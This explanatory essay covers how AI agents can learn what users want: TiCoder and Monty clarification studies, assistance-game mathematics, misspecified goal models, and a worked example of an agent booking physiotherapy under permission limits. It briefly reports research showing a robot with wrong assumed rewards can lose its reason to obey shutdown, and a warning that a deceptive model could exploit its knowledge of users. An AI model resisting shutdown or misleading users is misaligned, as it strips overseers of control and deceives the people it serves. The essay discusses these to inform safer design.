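If five of ten programs pass a test and the other five fail, the test scores 1, and either answer removes half of the programs. If nine pass and one fails, the test scores 0.11, and the likelier answer probably removes only one program.

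In a study, 15 people each tried to find the correct program among five suggestions, once with each of three versions of the assistant. One version only displayed the suggestions. Another first asked them to approve or reject two tests, and the third asked them to supply the correct outputs themselves.

| | Suggestions only | Approve or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
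| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving tests significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from supplying outputs and the differences in time could have been due to chance. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs to inspect, since correct answers left three or four suggestions instead of five. But with fewer programs, someone guessing would succeed at most 33% of the time instead of 20%, so this can't explain the whole improvement. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, although the study's table lists nine of the 15 as academics.

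The study also shows how confirmation can fail. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that the people who approved 0 might also have approved 3 if the system had suggested it. A wrong answer from the user makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting people skip a question.

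One good question may be enough to get most of the benefit of asking the user. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-turbo's first program was right 70% of the time. TiCoder's top choice was right 81% of the time after one answer from a simulated user and 83% after five. The simulated user never made a mistake, so the TiCoder figures are an upper limit. The models are also several generations old.

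### How much a paraphrase reveals

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a newer system that uses recent models to check interpretations. Monty starts with one sentence about what a piece of code should do, such as a requirement that when the code inserts an element at a valid position in a list, that position then holds the new element. A language model writes five formal versions of the sentence. Monty tests whether each version runs properly and holds for the existing code. A model then translates each version back into English and compares the translation with the original, clause by clause.

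Monty doesn't automatically prefer an interpretation that the code satisfies, because the programmer may have written the sentence to find a bug. When one plausible interpretation holds for the code and another doesn't, Monty finds a case where they differ and asks the user about it. Similarly, an agent shouldn't decide that "nearby" includes 18 miles just because it has already found a clinic that far away.

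The next table compares each model's first answer with Monty's results on 96 of these tasks. The last column counts the tasks where Monty rejected every candidate as too different from the original sentence.

| Model | First answer: right | First answer: wrong | Monty: right | Monty: wrong | Monty: none accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 72 | 24 | 72 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-oss | 74 | 22 | 87 | 6 | 3 |
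| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 11 | 87 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 9 | 88 | 7 | 1 |

For the strongest models, Monty adds only one or two right answers. With GPT-5.5 it mainly helps by withholding wrong answers, which is useful if a person can step in when the system gives none. Claude Opus 4.8 gains little in either respect. In the tests, a program that knew the right answer simulated the user, and Monty rarely needed to ask it a question. On the main dataset, GPT-oss and Qwen2.5-Coder each had only nine cases where a question could lead to the right answer.

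The English translations were a weak test by themselves. Across all the datasets, a correct version of a sentence outscored a wrong one only about 66% of the time (chance would be 50%). In the insertion example, one faulty version got a perfect score. It failed when the inserted element was "null", a special value meaning nothing is there, but its English translation didn't mention null. Asking what should happen when someone inserts null exposed the difference.

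This suggests that an approval screen should show consequences as well as a summary. Pete could easily approve "a convenient appointment at a well-rated clinic" but object to "leave the hospital at 5.15 on Tuesday". Dijkstra made a related point in an earlier comment on programming languages that resemble ordinary text. He warned that someone who understands the problem but not programming will probably be satisfied if the familiar words let them recognise the problem. People can also stop reading approval screens if they see too many, so an agent should ask only about choices that matter.

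### Keeping the machine uncertain about the goal

Approval helps only if the agent treats a rejection as information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into a mathematical model now called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates the probabilities as it watches the person act.

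In their main example, $\theta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the person prefers paperclips to staples. Making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earns

$$\theta p + (1 - \theta) q$$

The person goes first and can make two items in total. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 1/3, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. After seeing two staples, its average estimate of $\theta$ is 1/6. It expects to earn 5/6 × 90 = 75 by making only staples and 50 by making 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples.

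The person can often do better by teaching the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone should make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever

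$$51 \geq 92(1-\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 51 \geq 92\theta$$

which means $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone would misread this.

Similarly, Pete's rejection of the first plan is evidence that some plans are worse than the agent estimated, and an agent rewarded for satisfying Pete has a reason to use that evidence. An uncertain agent also has a reason to obey a command to stop, because the command suggests that its current action is a mistake.

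The evidence from 2016 comes from a simulation without human participants. It used 500 randomly chosen goals in a grid world, where a robot watched a demonstration and then acted alone. Demonstrations designed to teach worked better than ones that simply earned the most reward. The robot learned best when it assumed the person was somewhat but not perfectly rational.

Calculating the best strategy is hard outside small examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a much faster method that also relaxed the assumption that humans are rational. But according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), planning with this method is still too slow for a robot to do while it works with someone. The 2026 paper exactly solves a special class of games in which one well-chosen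 action reveals the goal.

### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

An assistance game depends on the designer's assumptions about what people might want and how they act. If a person's real goal falls outside those assumptions, the robot can learn the wrong lesson from a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot away because she wants it to keep its distance. The robot's model includes features such as distance from the table, but not distance from people. Her push happens to change the robot's distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

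One reply is that a robot can detect when none of its assumed goals explains what a person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops this idea. If a person's push on the robot is unlikely under every goal, the robot assigns low confidence to all of them instead of choosing the one that fits best. Similarly, if Pete rejects nearby clinics, well-rated clinics and daytime appointments, his agent could conclude that something is missing from its list of what he might want. The agent still wouldn't know that his mother wants a home visit, and it wouldn't detect that the list was incomplete if a wrong goal happened to explain his choices well.

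The model of how people act can be wrong too. Lazarski and Fisac illustrate this with two block shapes. To build shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone expects someone building B to choose the side half the time. If it starts with probability $b$ on shape A and sees a block go at the side, its new estimate is

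$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b$ at 25%, the estimate rises only to 40%, so the robot still finishes shape B. Putting the block on top instead also leads to shape B, so a person who wants A has no move that prevents the mistake.

A robot that expects people to choose informative moves does better. Someone who wants B can make that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot can take a block at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this gives the person more control even if they aren't deliberately teaching. Their experiment uses simple block-building, and the robot's list of possible shapes always includes the right one.

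People may also still be working out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies robots that help people who learn their preferences by trying things. In its simulations, robots that ignored this learning were worse than no help in almost every case. A robot with the wrong model of how the person learns could also fail to help. Pete didn't realize he objected to rush hour until he saw a plan, so an agent shouldn't treat his first request as a settled preference.

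*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the assumed rewards can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command, for instance if every goal it considers favours continuing. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. For Lucy, this would mean a cancel button that works whatever the agent has inferred about her wishes.

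### Helping each side understand the other

Sometimes the person holds the mistaken belief. In an example from *Expectation Alignment* (2024), someone wants a robot to reach a place by pressing a switch, but the switches work the opposite way from what the person thinks. No reward can make the robot both press the switch the person expects and reach the place they want. Lucy would have a similar problem if she asked for a clinic with excellent ratings because she thought the ratings measured recovery, when they measured the comfort of the waiting room. Her agent would have to explain the ratings before it could sensibly follow her instruction.

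In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands during a conversation, and offer explanations without waiting for the user to ask the right question. This should help the user build a better mental model of the machine. For example, an agent that knows Pete has never used it might tell him that it checks distances but not traffic.

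The proposal gives hypothetical examples but no experiments. Kim and colleagues accept that it would be hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the explanation they receive. They suggest measuring practical results, such as whether a conversation helps someone debug a model faster. This matters because, as the experiment with reasoning texts showed, people can follow an explanation without understanding what produced the answer.

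Kim and colleagues also warn that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could use its knowledge of the user to mislead them more effectively, so they think methods that examine a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Even without deception, a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in unwanted ways. For example, an agent that infers that Lucy dislikes details might leave out an important detail about insurance.

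Understanding each other better also makes it easier to fix mistakes. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who worked on systems that use language models. They distinguish three ways of working, mainly by who has to notice and correct misunderstandings. The table applies each way of working to Pete's rush-hour problem.

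| Way of working | How Pete gets a better plan | Who does the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot assistance | He receives a finished plan and changes it himself | Pete |
| Weak collaboration | He keeps rewording the request until a plan suits him | Mostly Pete |
| Grounded collaboration | The agent shows the journey times it assumed, and he corrects them | Both |

A long conversation can still be poor collaboration if only the person is diagnosing the misunderstandings. To improve collaboration, the interviewees said they narrowed the task or split it into stages, asked the system to show its assumptions and uncertainty, and provided explicit ways to revise or roll back its work. These are reasonable conditions for repair, but the interviews didn't measure how well they work. Restated assumptions also need care, as the null example shows, because a paraphrase can look correct and still hide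 the difference that needs repair.

### Lucy's request, worked through

Suppose Lucy tells her agent, "Mum needs physio, biweekly or something. Find somewhere good that isn't a pain to get to. Pete and I will share the driving." The design below combines these measures, with details invented for illustration.

The agent first records the parts that software can check:

```
patient      mother's patient record number
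treatment    8 sessions, 2 per week (source: doctor's prescription)
insurance    insurer must confirm this clinic and this treatment
driver       Lucy or Pete must be free for the whole journey
allowed      search; hold an appointment for 24 hours
ask first    confirm an appointment; pay; send medical details
stop         release every held appointment
```

The frequency comes from the prescription, so the agent doesn't have to guess what "biweekly" means. If the prescription didn't give a frequency, the field would be set to "unknown" and the agent would contact the doctor's office. A separate program enforces the permissions and the stop command.

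The agent has to infer the rest. "Somewhere good" probably refers to the quality of treatment, so the agent looks for ratings of that. "Isn't a pain to get to" could mean a short drive, a drive outside rush hour or easy parking. The agent keeps all three possibilities and allows some probability that the family wants something else. It also records that these are guesses, so that it doesn't later treat them as Lucy's instructions.

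Next, it looks for plans that would distinguish between the most likely interpretations of the request, and it holds an appointment for each plan. It shows both plans to Lucy and Pete because Pete will do some of the driving.

| | University Hospital | Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment rating | Excellent | Very good |
| Sessions | Tuesday and Thursday, 4.15 pm | Tuesday and Friday, 10.30 am |
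| Drive home | 50 minutes, in rush hour | 15 minutes |
| Insurance | Confirmed by the insurer | Confirmed by the insurer |

They can choose either plan, answer "neither" and explain why, or say they aren't sure. If Pete chooses Mill Lane, the agent gives more weight to avoiding rush hour, but it doesn't assume he will always put convenience before ratings. It shows him all the dates and asks for permission before confirming the eight sessions, because a plan that suits him this Tuesday may clash with something next month.

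The order of the steps depends on what the family can undo.

| Action | Can they undo it? | When the agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an appointment | Yes, at no cost | Before asking |
| Add sessions to a calendar | Yes | After they choose a plan |
| Confirm the sessions | Until the clinic's cancellation deadline | After they approve the dates |
| Pay a deposit | Only if the clinic gives refunds | After they approve the amount and terms |
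| Send medical details | No, the clinic has already seen them | Last, and only to the chosen clinic |

If Pete's mother then tells him that she would rather have a physiotherapist visit her at home, he can choose "neither" and tell the agent why. The agent releases both appointments and searches again, this time including home visits. Neither clinic has received her medical details, because the agent asked about free times without saying who the patient was.
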